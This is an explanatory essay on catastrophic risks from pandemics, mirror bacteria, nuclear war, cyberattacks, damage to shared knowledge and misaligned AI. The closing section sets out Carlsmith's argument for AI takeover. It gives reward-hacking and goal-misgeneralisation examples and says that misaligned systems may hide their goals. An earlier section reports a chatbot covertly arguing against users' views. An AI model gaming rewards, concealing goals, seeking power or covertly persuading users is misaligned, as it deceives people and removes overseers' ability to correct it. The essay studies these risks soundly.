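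Human choices contribute even to natural pandemics, so Ord's 2020 book lists "naturally" arising pandemics among the man-made risks. People keep enormous numbers of farm animals in crowded conditions, where diseases can develop and pass to humans. They also live in dense cities and travel by air, so a local outbreak can reach other continents within days. In an older example, Europeans who sailed to the Americas carried natural diseases to people with no immunity, and by one estimate the resulting epidemics killed 90% of the indigenous population.

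This affects how reassuring humanity's long survival is. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used the track record of the genus *Homo* to estimate that natural hazards have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance per year of causing human extinction, or less than about 1 in 8,700 per century. The estimate works well for asteroids, which hit the Earth no more often than they did 100,000 years ago. It works less well for pandemics, because early humans lived in small, scattered groups, and a disease that killed one group often had no way to reach the next. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins also report Baum's warning that the estimate doesn't account for the fragility of modern civilization. Other changes have made humanity safer, including vaccines and a much larger, more widely spread population.

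#### How likely is extinction?

Estimates of the risk from engineered pandemics differ greatly. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call the probability that an engineered agent would be the main cause of human extinction "extremely low", though they don't rule it out. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 over the coming century. His figure includes unrecoverable collapse as well as extinction, so the two estimates aren't directly comparable, but 1 in 30 is hard to reconcile with "extremely low" unless collapse makes up most of it. Neither estimate is based on a record of similar events, because there have been none.

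Isolated populations are the main obstacle to extinction by disease. Jehn and colleagues cite studies of Covid-19 in which islands had 64.8 excess deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 194.3 elsewhere, even though the islands were generally less well prepared on paper. In 2020 and 2021, places that tried to keep the virus out or eliminate it had slightly fewer deaths than normal, while other places had 166.5 excess deaths per 100,000. Many of the successful places were islands, so the figures don't isolate the effect of policy, but they do show that a population with warning and a controllable border can avoid most of the harm. A stealth pathogen would arrive without warning, and closing the border afterwards would save nobody.

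#### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins mainly from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. In 2024, a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research aimed at creating one. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report the group's concern that mirror bacteria would probably evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and resist the organisms that eat ordinary bacteria.

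Defences against bacteria often depend on recognising molecules by their shape, as a right-handed glove fits only a right hand. If these defences failed against mirror bacteria, the bacteria could spread through the environment as an invasive species and cause lethal infections in many kinds of organism at once. The group described a potential risk "of unprecedented scope and scale".

Mirror life belongs in the biological domain because an organism causes the harm. It differs from a pandemic in that people could catch the infection from soil, water or food without meeting an infected person, and it might also destroy the crops and ecosystems they depend on. In the scheme of *Defence in Depth*, a virus is a vector risk because people carry it, while mirror bacteria would be closer to a ubiquity or habitat risk. A remote island that closed its ports could still be vulnerable to bacteria carried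 by birds or the wind.

The usual argument that isolated groups would survive a pandemic is therefore weaker for mirror bacteria, which makes extinction easier to imagine. The threat remains hypothetical, and no one knows how well such an organism would compete outside a laboratory. It is unusually preventable, because mirror bacteria are very unlikely to arise unless somebody builds them. In a classification by origin, an escape would have been an unseen risk before scientists recognised the danger, but since the 2024 warning it would count as an accident.

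### Nuclear risk

Nuclear risk concerns weapons, so it does not normally include accidents at nuclear power stations. The Chernobyl and Fukushima disasters forced many people from their homes, but a damaged reactor can't burn a hundred cities, as a nuclear war could. Spreading radioactive material with ordinary explosives is also a different kind of threat, with no obvious way to become global.

The nuclear domain has unusually few possible actors, because starting a nuclear war still generally requires a government, or at least its weapons. A biologist in an ordinary laboratory, by contrast, might one day be able to start a pandemic. Jehn and colleagues list nine nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. The number of warheads worldwide peaked at more than 70,000 in the 1980s. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins give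 a more recent total of about 12,500, nearly 90% of them held by the United States and Russia.

#### Choice, escalation and false alarm

A nuclear war could begin through escalation or a false alarm, as in the two imaginary wars, or by choice. A government might strike first because it expects to gain or fears that its enemy is about to attack. False alarms have happened. In 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported several incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the system had malfunctioned.

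These causes can combine. A false alarm is more dangerous during a crisis, when an attack seems plausible and commanders may have only minutes to decide. Ord thinks Russia's invasion of Ukraine brought nuclear powers substantially closer to war, though not as close as the Cuban missile crisis did. Both Russia and the United States used more threatening language about nuclear retaliation and took steps to make their weapons readier. Such measures can be meant to deter an attack, but they also make mistakes more dangerous.

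Jehn and colleagues note that a conflict involving the United States, Britain or France might draw in the rest of NATO, whose members have promised to defend each other. Countries that rely on American protection, such as Japan and Australia, might also be at greater risk. The blast and fire would still leave large parts of the world untouched, especially in the Southern Hemisphere, where no country has nuclear weapons. A nuclear war would endanger everyone mainly by causing food shortages.

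#### The famine pathway

Whether a war causes a nuclear winter depends partly on how high the smoke from burning cities, factories and oilfields rises. Rain can quickly wash out soot at lower altitudes, but soot above the clouds may stay for years and spread around the world. Temperatures and rainfall then drop, growing seasons shorten, and harvests fail in many countries at once. Governments might then ban food exports to protect their own people, leaving countries that depend on imports with nothing to buy.

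Xia and colleagues produced the best-known estimates, which ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins summarise. In their models, more than 2 billion people, about a quarter of the world's population, could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion, or over 60%, after one between the United States and Russia. If the smaller figure is right, a war between two countries with a small share of the world's warheads could reach even the strictest of the death-toll thresholds described earlier for a global catastrophe.

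Reisner and colleagues predict less soot, with less of it spreading through the atmosphere, and therefore milder effects. The disagreement is largely about fires. Researchers have to estimate how much material in a modern city would burn, how much of it would turn into soot, and whether the fires would be intense enough to lift that soot above the rain. Errors in these estimates carry through to every later step, so even a very detailed crop model can't make up for a wrong estimate of smoke. No one can run a realistic experiment, and the burning of Hiroshima in 1945 is a poor guide to hundreds of modern cities burning at once.

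In *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine traced the possible chain of effects from the weapons used through fire, smoke and climate to food and society. They found important uncertainties along that chain and called for more research. The estimates of 2 billion and 5 billion deaths are best read as what could happen if a great deal of soot reaches the upper atmosphere, not as forecasts of what any nuclear war would do.

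The death toll would also depend on what people did after the war. Jehn and colleagues describe foods that could be produced with little sunlight, including seaweed, fungi grown on wood and protein that microbes make from natural gas. Some of these would require factories, expertise and plans to be in place beforehand. Trade could matter as much as technology. When the eruption of Mount Tambora in 1815 cooled the climate, Europe avoided famine only because it could import food from Russia, according to one study in their review. Such imports would be much less likely after a war between Russia and NATO.

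#### How likely is extinction?

Cooling would be worst at high northern latitudes. One study in the review by Jehn and colleagues found that frozen ground could damage most drinking water systems north of 25 degrees latitude, which includes almost all of Europe and the United States. Australia and New Zealand would fare better, because the ocean moderates their climate and they produce plenty of food. Scientists disagree about whether damage to the ozone layer would expose survivors to dangerous ultraviolet light.

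Even under the higher estimate by Xia and colleagues, nearly 3 billion people survive. *Defence in Depth* describes an imaginary war, started by a false alarm, in which nuclear winter kills everyone. That is a worse outcome than these models predict. Ord likewise says there is no known scientific pathway by which an all-out war with current arsenals would lead to human extinction, and no solid account of how such a war would permanently end civilization.

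Ord's reassurance about extinction applies to current arsenals and might not hold in a future with several times as many weapons. He thinks stockpiles will probably grow, perhaps by a lot. New START, the last major treaty limiting American and Russian weapons, could not be extended beyond early 2026. The MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, withdrew from the field.

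ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins also consider it unlikely that nuclear war would cause extinction directly, but they expect it to severely weaken humanity's response to other threats. In the escalated war described in the previous section, for example, a later disaster kills the survivors. An unrecoverable collapse therefore seems a more plausible existential outcome of nuclear war than immediate extinction, although one would still have to explain why billions of survivors never rebuilt.

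A nuclear warhead that explodes very high above a country produces an electromagnetic pulse, which could disable electrical equipment over a wide area but might not burn cities or cause a nuclear winter. A list that sorts risks by the means used to cause harm puts this under nuclear risk. Jehn and colleagues sort catastrophes by how the harm unfolds, so they group the pulse with solar storms and large cyberattacks under "global catastrophic infrastructure loss".

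### Cyber risk

Cyber risk requires an attack, which may be theft, sabotage or extortion by anyone from a teenager to an intelligence service. The domain therefore excludes accidental software faults, solar storms that disable power grids and anchors that cut undersea cables. Some organisations use "cyber" more loosely for any serious computer failure.

Most cyberattacks are far below the scale of a catastrophe. *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity* (Lee, 2026) lists cyberattacks among four "existential threats", along with bioterrorism, but its examples involve intrusion and stolen data. In one, an attacker used AI to break into nine Mexican government agencies and compromised about 400 million records. A breach of that size can affect almost everyone in a country, but people can survive a loss of privacy.

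To kill on a large scale, an attack has to work through something else:

- A long blackout could stop water pumps, fuel deliveries, refrigeration and factories.
- Tampering with industrial controls could damage equipment or make water unsafe.
- An attack on banks could stop people from buying food that was still in the shops.
- Interference with military systems could make a government believe that it was under nuclear attack.

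Electricity is probably the most important of these, because almost all other infrastructure needs it. The overall effect can be worse than the initial damage suggests. Jehn and colleagues cite Japan in the Second World War, where the destruction of about 30% of industrial capacity reduced production by around 80%.

#### The case for treating cyber as a route

Jehn and colleagues group malicious software, electromagnetic pulses and solar storms together because any of them could make a power grid fail across a continent, and people would need water, food and medicine whatever the cause. They add that a pandemic could cause the same failure if enough people stopped going to work. Stockpiles, local power generation and radios that don't depend on the grid would help in every case.

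The deaths from a cyberattack would also belong to another category. A nuclear war started by a false signal that hackers planted would count as a nuclear catastrophe, and a pandemic that began when hackers opened the doors of a high-security laboratory would count as a biological one. It is hard to think of a global catastrophe that would still count as "cyber" after excluding nuclear war, disease and failed infrastructure. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins reviewed the most discussed possible causes of human extinction and did not give cyberattacks a separate heading.

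#### The case for treating cyber as a domain

An attacker, unlike a solar storm, can choose targets and timing. They can study a country's defences, wait for the coldest week of winter and disable the backup systems first. They could also hit electricity, banks and telephones together, even in places that are far apart. Storms and equipment failures are usually limited by geography, whereas a flaw in widely used software exists everywhere people have installed it. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, mentions a warning by the head of the internet company Cloudflare that AI could threaten existing encryption standards, which organisations around the world share.

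Preventing cyberattacks also requires its own experts, because skills such as repairing software differ from those needed to forecast hazards such as solar storms. Governments have agencies for this work, including Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. If a domain is a set of risks that the same specialists study and the same institutions manage, cyber qualifies more clearly than some others on the list of eight.

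Cyber risk can look like only a route to other disasters, and biological risk has some of the same features. A pandemic can cause blackouts, and a pathogen can cause famine by killing crops. But a pathogen can also kill millions of people directly, while software rarely kills anyone without affecting another system first.

#### AI-assisted attacks in late 2026

Recent events have strengthened the argument for specialised attention. In November 2026, Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon (2026), in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, described for the NCSC how attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", tools in which AI agents carry out many steps of an intrusion. Security teams originally used such tools to test their own defences. The agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*), and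 private security companies were also tracking the increase (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*).

The tools search more thoroughly than people do, learn from failed attempts immediately, and cost little to run, but they don't give a typical attacker any fundamentally new ability. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses involved were new and that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were also easy to notice, although the agency warned that those from future tools might be harder to notice.

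The evidence had been less clear three weeks earlier. On 3 November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months. At that time, experts had not yet seen exploitation increase to match the surge in newly discovered flaws, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). That doesn't necessarily conflict with a rise since September. The number of AI-assisted incidents could grow from a low base while most of the new flaws remained unused, and victims may have reported some incidents late.

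According to Skinner, the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) issued its own alert on 5 December about campaigns since at least October against organisations worldwide in several critical infrastructure sectors. The FBI didn't identify the attackers or say which American agencies they had targeted. It counted government and law enforcement as critical infrastructure, so the term would cover attacks that don't disrupt physical services, such as a theft of police records.

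The alert focused on one of the tools, ARTEX, which both criminals and state-sponsored groups have used. Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, reports that the FBI wants organisations to contain such attacks automatically but keep human approval for payments. An automated attack may move too fast for a person to decide in time whether to disconnect a computer.

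An American warning from August is the closest link to the catastrophic pathway. Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, describes attackers who used AI-generated programs to look for weaknesses in industrial controllers, which the energy, water and agricultural industries use to run pumps and monitor equipment. Federal agencies called this an "active threat" that could lead to accidents and cascading failures. They described reconnaissance and the development of capabilities, which is evidence of preparation more than of physical harm.

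The NCSC's news release *Cyber chief* (2026) forecast AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years, and a post in December described a "major step change" in AI's offensive ability. But the NCSC's annual review, in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), judged that AI was unlikely to fundamentally change what hostile actors want. Thieves generally need banks to keep working, and spies need their targets to keep sending messages. More attacks therefore don't increase the risk of a global catastrophe in proportion, although AI does give better tools to the few people who want mass destruction.

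#### The November outages

A series of failures in November 2026 showed how hard it can be to apply a definition based on attacks. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, list the main ones:

- On 11 November, a fault interrupted Microsoft's email and workplace services around the world.
- On 13 November, a network malfunction at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights from taking off across the United States for more than four hours. It was the longest nationwide stop in 25 years.
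- On 16 November, a software bug delayed payments at the bank JPMorgan Chase and caused nervousness throughout the financial system.
- On 17 November, Apple and the hotel company Marriott had disruptions, and an internal network at the US National Security Agency (NSA) went down.

The failures looked to some people like a coordinated attack because they came so close together. *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026) reports that they also set off panic buying. But the government and the companies said there was no evidence that the disruptions were connected or caused by a cyberattack. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix and said that AI was not responsible.

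The NSA outage is harder to classify. AI had recently helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and organisations were hurrying to repair them before attackers could exploit them. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some NSA systems failed to restart properly after these repairs. By his account, the outage happened only because of the threat of an attack, even though no attacker touched the network.

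In a real attack the same month, somebody broke into an unclassified system at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), according to a person familiar with the incident. The breach didn't involve classified information or cause any disruption that the public would notice. Under the strict definition, it is still a cyber event, while the grounding of the country's aircraft is not.

This makes sense for people trying to catch criminals, who need to know whether a crime took place, but it is awkward for anyone measuring the danger from fragile computer systems. It is probably best to treat cyber as a domain when working on prevention and as a route to catastrophe when estimating outcomes. Security agencies can then concentrate on attackers, while planners prepare for long failures of power, payments and communications without waiting to learn who or what caused them.

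#### How likely is extinction?

A global catastrophe caused by a cyberattack is conceivable, but no comparable event has occurred. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) class attacks on a country's financial system or infrastructure as catastrophic risks and say that humanity could generally recover from such risks. They count a risk as catastrophic if it affects about a tenth of the world's population, which is a much lower threshold than killing a tenth. A week without electronic payments in India or China would meet it even if nobody died.

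A blackout lasting many months could kill very large numbers of people, particularly in cities that need constant deliveries of food. The effects would be uneven. Jehn and colleagues point out that farmers who use little artificial fertiliser or pesticide would probably harvest about as much as they do now. Older power grids may also have an advantage. After Russian attacks disrupted digital parts of Ukraine's grid, workers returned it to manual control, which may be impossible in more modern systems.

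To cause extinction directly, a cyberattack would have to kill even people who barely use computers, and software has no obvious way to do that. The existential danger from cyberattacks is therefore almost entirely indirect. An attack could start a nuclear war, help somebody release a pathogen, or leave society too weak to survive another disaster.

The table compares the domains in the cases that could become global catastrophes. The times are approximate, and one domain can include both very fast and very slow events.

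| | Biological | Nuclear | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | nobody, a careless laboratory, a small group or a state | nine nuclear-armed states | criminals, small groups or states |
| Spread | infection and travel; mirror bacteria might also spread through the environment | missiles and alliances, then soot and the loss of food trade | shared software and networks, then failures of power, water or payments |
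| Speed | weeks to years | hours for the destruction of cities; months to years for famine | minutes to days for the attack; weeks or months for the worst effects |
| Warning time | days to months after the first cases, but almost none for a stealth pathogen | minutes for a missile attack, perhaps weeks in a growing crisis, and months before food runs out | often none, even if experts already know about the weakness |
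| Possible outcome | global catastrophe; extinction is unlikely, but an engineered agent or mirror bacteria might cause it | global catastrophe and possibly unrecoverable collapse; direct extinction is unlikely with current arsenals | usually local or national disruption; global catastrophe is possible through infrastructure or war, and there is no known direct path to extinction |

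## When does damage to shared knowledge become catastrophic?

Epistemic (knowledge-related) risk is the risk of damage to a society's ability to form accurate beliefs and act on them together. Like a cyberattack, such damage kills hardly anyone directly, so it is unclear whether it could be a catastrophe in itself or only makes other catastrophes more likely.

*Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (Seger, Avin and colleagues, 2020) helped establish "epistemic security" as a category of its own. In an epistemically secure society, people can reliably protect the processes by which they produce, distribute, acquire and assess reliable information. The researchers were interested in crises such as pandemics, when people have to act together quickly, and held workshops on hypothetical ones. *Epistemic security*, a guide from GFMD, a network of organisations that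 support journalism, distinguishes the concept from "information integrity", which is about the quality of the content itself. Grey and Segerie use "epistemic erosion" for a slow decline that AI could cause.

Ordinary misinformation is a smaller problem. Suppose a rumour spreads during an epidemic that tap water carries the disease. In a healthy society, a laboratory tests the water, newspapers report the result, and most people believe it. The damage is epistemic if no laboratory can do the test, or if people no longer believe laboratories. Such damage can occur even without false claims. Seger and colleagues warn that so much information now competes for people's attention that an essential warning may not reach them. They also describe deliberate or careless interference by "adversaries and blunderers", closed communities that reject unwelcome information, and technology that makes it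 harder to judge whether to trust a source.

Societies also fail to act on problems they understand. Governments can agree about the causes of global warming and still argue over who should pay to stop it. It seems best to leave such conflicts of interest out of epistemic risk, because including them would bring most of politics into the domain.

### Persuasion at scale

AI systems are now more persuasive than human experts, at least in writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with 18,978 conversations. They published the first results in June 2026 and a follow-up in November. In three of the experiments, participants rated a position on British policy from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with a partner who argued for it, and then rated it again. Nobody told them whether the partner was a person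 or an AI system.

In the first two experiments, AI raised ratings by about 14 points more than a chat about a neutral topic. It beat debaters from world championships by 6 points, and in the third experiment it beat professional canvassers by almost as much. Debaters who had practised against the AI still trailed it by about 4 points. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence and canvassers by about 7 pence, even though their firm had raised money for the charity for years.

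The AI's main advantage seems to be volume. It wrote messages of about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When limited to roughly human speed and length, the AI did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims in its conversations fell from about 37 to 12. Across the experiments, the number of such claims strongly predicted how far people changed their minds, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

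A good argument for a true conclusion also changes minds, so persuasion alone isn't epistemic damage. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites nine trials across which conversations with AI considerably weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. More worryingly, accuracy gave a persuader little advantage. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

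Outside an experiment, few people sit down for a long argument with a chatbot. Velez and colleagues therefore built their own chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they divided the participants into three groups:

- For one group, the chatbot quietly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.
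- A second group used the same chatbot without this instruction.
- A third group also used the ordinary chatbot, but at the end had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert argument shifted support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), so the true effect on this question may be zero. The single open conversation shifted it by 21 points. These are changes in the share of people who support the policy, so they aren't comparable with the points on the 0-to-100 scale above. On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the open conversation's.

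The covert chatbot had few opportunities to persuade. It mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to bring it up. The mentions were also short. People whose earlier conversations had offered more openings went on to receive more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest openings, but they were no more persuaded. Weekly surveys also showed no clear build-up over time. This is evidence against the fear that small nudges add up, at least over two months.

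The gap between 1 and 21 points probably exaggerates the long-term difference. Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas some people in the covert group had last seen an argument weeks earlier. If open persuasion fades as it did in the British experiments, the gap would narrow. A determined company could also train a model to be more persuasive or steer it for years. It might lose customers, though, since users found even this restrained version slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

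Neither study shows anything close to a catastrophe. A one-point shift could decide a close election, which would be serious, but voters could still find out what the policy was and change their minds again.

### Fabricated evidence

AI can also produce convincing pictures, recordings and documents of things that never happened. The 2026 US midterm elections were the first in which campaigns spent heavily on AI-made advertising. The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, looked for such ads in news reports, disclaimers and its own recordings. *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reports that the group had found 164 by early September, up from 33 in May. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that it had found 220 by 11 October. Campaigns had spent more than $137 million on those ads,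 compared with less than $50,000 that the group detected in 2024.

Spending on promoting AI-generated ads in the midterms reached $187 million, and about 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026), which cites the journalism institute Poynter. The midterm spending was over 3,000 times the 2024 figure, mainly because that figure was so small.

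AI-made ads were still a small part of the campaign. As of May, they made up about 1% of the nearly $2 billion spent on ads for congressional and governors' races, based on figures in the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026). In the two weeks to 11 October, advertisers spent $463 million on Senate races alone, based on the party totals in the group's *2026 Elections* (2026). That is more than three times what advertisers in all races had spent on known AI-made ads up to then. The true share is higher, because no federal rule requires campaigns to disclose AI use and the researchers can't detect every case.

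AI-made ads don't always contain fabricated evidence. Some campaigns used AI instead of stock footage to show a handshake. Others invented events, as in a Texas Senate ad in which the Democratic candidate, James Talarico, appeared to write in a Bible with a crayon and deliver a monologue about God and gender. The spending totals include both kinds of ad and don't measure how many voters believed anything false.

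More than 70% of the videos had no disclaimer, but requiring one might not help much. Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that labelling messages as AI-generated doesn't make them less persuasive. A label also doesn't show whether a claim is true, because ads can be honest or dishonest whether or not they use AI.

### Loss of trust in true evidence

People who know that recordings are easy to fake may stop believing real ones. A politician can then dismiss a genuine recording as fake, even if nobody has ever made a fake of that politician. Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan Media Project, told Rogelberg that voters may be tempted to decide "I'm not going to believe anything".

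Distrust of all video could do more harm than any particular deception, because people who reject all video lose a way of learning about every event, not just the one that was faked. Grey and Segerie describe a form of learned helplessness in which people stop looking for the truth because checking seems futile. Falling trust also makes people less willing to believe fact-checkers, even as they need them more.

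It also makes the problem hard to fix. A campaign that taught people to distrust every video would protect them from fakes but might lead them to ignore a real evacuation warning. Seger and colleagues similarly caution that fixes for individual threats can do more harm than good, because the threats are connected. They recommend mapping the whole system by which a society produces and shares information, and asking how an adversary might attack it.

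### Dependence on a few AI systems

If most people get their information from the same few AI systems, a fault in one of them can mislead millions at once. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. People noticed quickly because the claims were so out of place. A subtler error in an answer about medicine or history might last much longer, especially if journalists and teachers used the same system to check it.

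The experiment by Velez and colleagues is reassuring about deliberate manipulation. Covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outside auditors can ask it the same questions repeatedly and look for changes. Such audits are less helpful against an unintentional error that the auditors share. The participants also kept all their other sources of information, so the experiment couldn't show what would happen without them.

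Grey and Segerie discuss two dangers. AI systems could displace human experts as the authorities that everyone trusts, which would spread the same errors everywhere. They could also give each user a personalised version of events, leaving people without enough common ground to settle disagreements. More variety among AI systems could help with the first danger, but it would worsen the second if each system reflected a different group's beliefs.

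### Loss of the skill to check

People who leave research, writing and judgement to AI may lose the ability to recognise its mistakes. Grey and Segerie compare this to satellite navigation, which they say has weakened people's sense of direction. They expect weaker skills to make people depend more on AI, which would weaken those skills further. This is an argument by analogy, and most people can safely give up a skill if enough specialists keep it, as has happened with growing food.

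In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants' suspicion that their AI partner had "lied or made things up" had almost no relation to the share of its claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). This suggests that a society can't rely on ordinary users to catch mistakes during a conversation. It doesn't show that AI had damaged the participants' judgement, because nobody measured how well they could detect errors before they used it.

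### A catastrophe in itself or a risk factor?

Epistemic damage can be treated as a risk factor for other catastrophes because the layers of defence described earlier depend partly on knowledge. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that people usually avoid activities they recognise as harmful, and may cooperate against a disaster once they recognise it. Asbestos came into widespread use before people understood that it damaged their health, and the same ignorance about a more dangerous technology could be catastrophic.

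Covid-19 is a milder example, in which false claims made a disease harder to control. False claims about cures, face coverings and the origin of the virus made a united response harder, according to *Tackling misinformation during crisis*, an article from the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

Effects on several layers can compound quickly. In the earlier invented example of a virus, the overall risk of extinction was 1 in 5,000. If public distrust made each of the three probabilities behind that figure 1.5 times as large, the risk would rise to about 1 in 1,500, more than three times as high. Distrust could also weaken the defences against several other threats at the same time.

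Grey and Segerie come closest to treating epistemic damage as a catastrophe in itself. Democratic government, science and markets need some agreement about what counts as evidence, and they think this agreement could disappear without any single decisive failure. For example, a newspaper saves money by publishing AI-written articles, and researchers use AI to publish faster. Some of their papers contain invented references, which later papers repeat until the sources support one another. Each decision makes sense to the person making it, but eventually checking a fact takes more effort than almost anyone will make.

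Part of the disagreement is about definitions. If a global catastrophe requires a certain number of deaths, damage to shared knowledge can meet that threshold only through events such as disease, war or famine. An existential catastrophe doesn't require deaths, so a civilization that permanently lost the ability to recognize its mistakes might qualify, even if its people lived comfortably.

The hardest claim to defend is that the damage would be permanent. Many false beliefs get corrected because acting on them makes crops fail or bridges collapse. Humanity also developed modern science when false beliefs about nature were widespread, so a society that lost its scientific institutions could presumably rebuild them. New technology helps too. International Security Journal's *Exploring epistemic security* argues that good information has never been easier to produce and share, although people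 still have to respond to it.

However, people have few chances to learn about rare dangers from experience, and humanity can't learn from its own extinction the way farmers can learn from a bad harvest. This is a good reason to worry about damage to shared knowledge, but it supports the view that such damage is a risk factor, since the extinction would still need another cause.

For the damage to be permanent without another catastrophe, several things would have to go wrong together. It would have to affect the whole world, or people could learn again from a country that had escaped it. Reliable older records would have to disappear or become impossible to tell from fakes. The skills needed to test claims would have to die out, and something would have to stop people from relearning them. Market incentives alone probably couldn't make the damage permanent, because banks that lose money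 and armies that lose battles over false reports have a reason to pay for true ones. Reliable knowledge would survive at least among those who could afford it, which would be bad for democracy but would let them rebuild shared knowledge.

A regime that controlled all information could keep everyone else from recovering, and so could AI systems that people could no longer correct. But these cases would be classified as authoritarian lock-in and loss of control over AI. Epistemic damage is therefore usually better treated as a risk factor than as a catastrophe with its own probability. Even temporary damage could determine whether a catastrophe happens, for example if governments had to respond to an engineered pandemic or decide how to control a dangerous new technology during ten years of confusion.

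## What belongs under misaligned AI?

The domain of misaligned AI is named after an actor, an AI system with goals that its developers or users did not intend, and it includes harm by any means. Such a system could use a virus or a cyberattack, or take over more and more decisions. In the core case, called loss of control, a very capable system with unintended goals gains power and people can no longer correct or stop it. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) uses "AI takeover" for cases in which AI systems seize power in a way that leads to human disempowerment.

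Thorstad (2026) compares several philosophers' definitions of misalignment in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Ngo and Bales call an AI system's goals misaligned if they are undesirable from a human perspective. Dung calls them misaligned if they differ from the goals its designers want it to have. A system that faithfully helps its designers build a dictatorship is misaligned by Ngo and Bales's definition but not by Dung's.

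Misalignment also comes in degrees. Thorstad gives the mild example of a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. A takeover would require far worse misalignment, such as a system that places so little value on human control that it would sacrifice that control to reach another goal.

### The argument for takeover

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, breaks the argument into six premises about what will happen by 2070:

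1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power works.
2. People have strong incentives to build and use them.
3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would seek it but still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems in use do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause damage of, say, more than a trillion dollars.
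5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity.
6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

Each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true, so a reader can give each a probability and multiply them. Carlsmith arrived at about 5% in 2021 and more than 10% a year later, but called his estimate highly unstable.

#### Will people build such systems?

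Carlsmith defines high capability as outperforming the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy, engineering and persuasion. He argues that human abilities are nowhere near a natural limit, in reply to critics who doubt that anyone could build systems powerful enough to disempower humanity by 2070. A brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, and its cells fire at most a few hundred times a second. Computers have none of these constraints. AI has already beaten champion debaters at written persuasion, in the British experiments described earlier.

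One objection to the second premise is that narrow tools might do most of the useful work without making long-term plans. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) grants that specialisation generally has benefits, for AI as for people. But a company that wants a whole project finished could obviously use a system that can plan it. Developers might also create the ability to plan unintentionally, by making systems more sophisticated.

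#### Will the goals be badly wrong?

Developers can't write down everything people value, so in training they reward a system for a measurable substitute. The system may then find a way to earn the reward without doing the job. In one experiment, an agent earned its reward by keeping the number of visibly dry tomato plants low. It learned to put a bucket over its head so that it saw no plants.

Even a well-chosen reward can produce a goal that fails in new surroundings. One agent that learned to open chests with keys came to pursue the keys themselves. When researchers placed it where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Developers may not notice such errors, because large AI systems are hard to interpret and a system with bad goals may have reasons to hide them.

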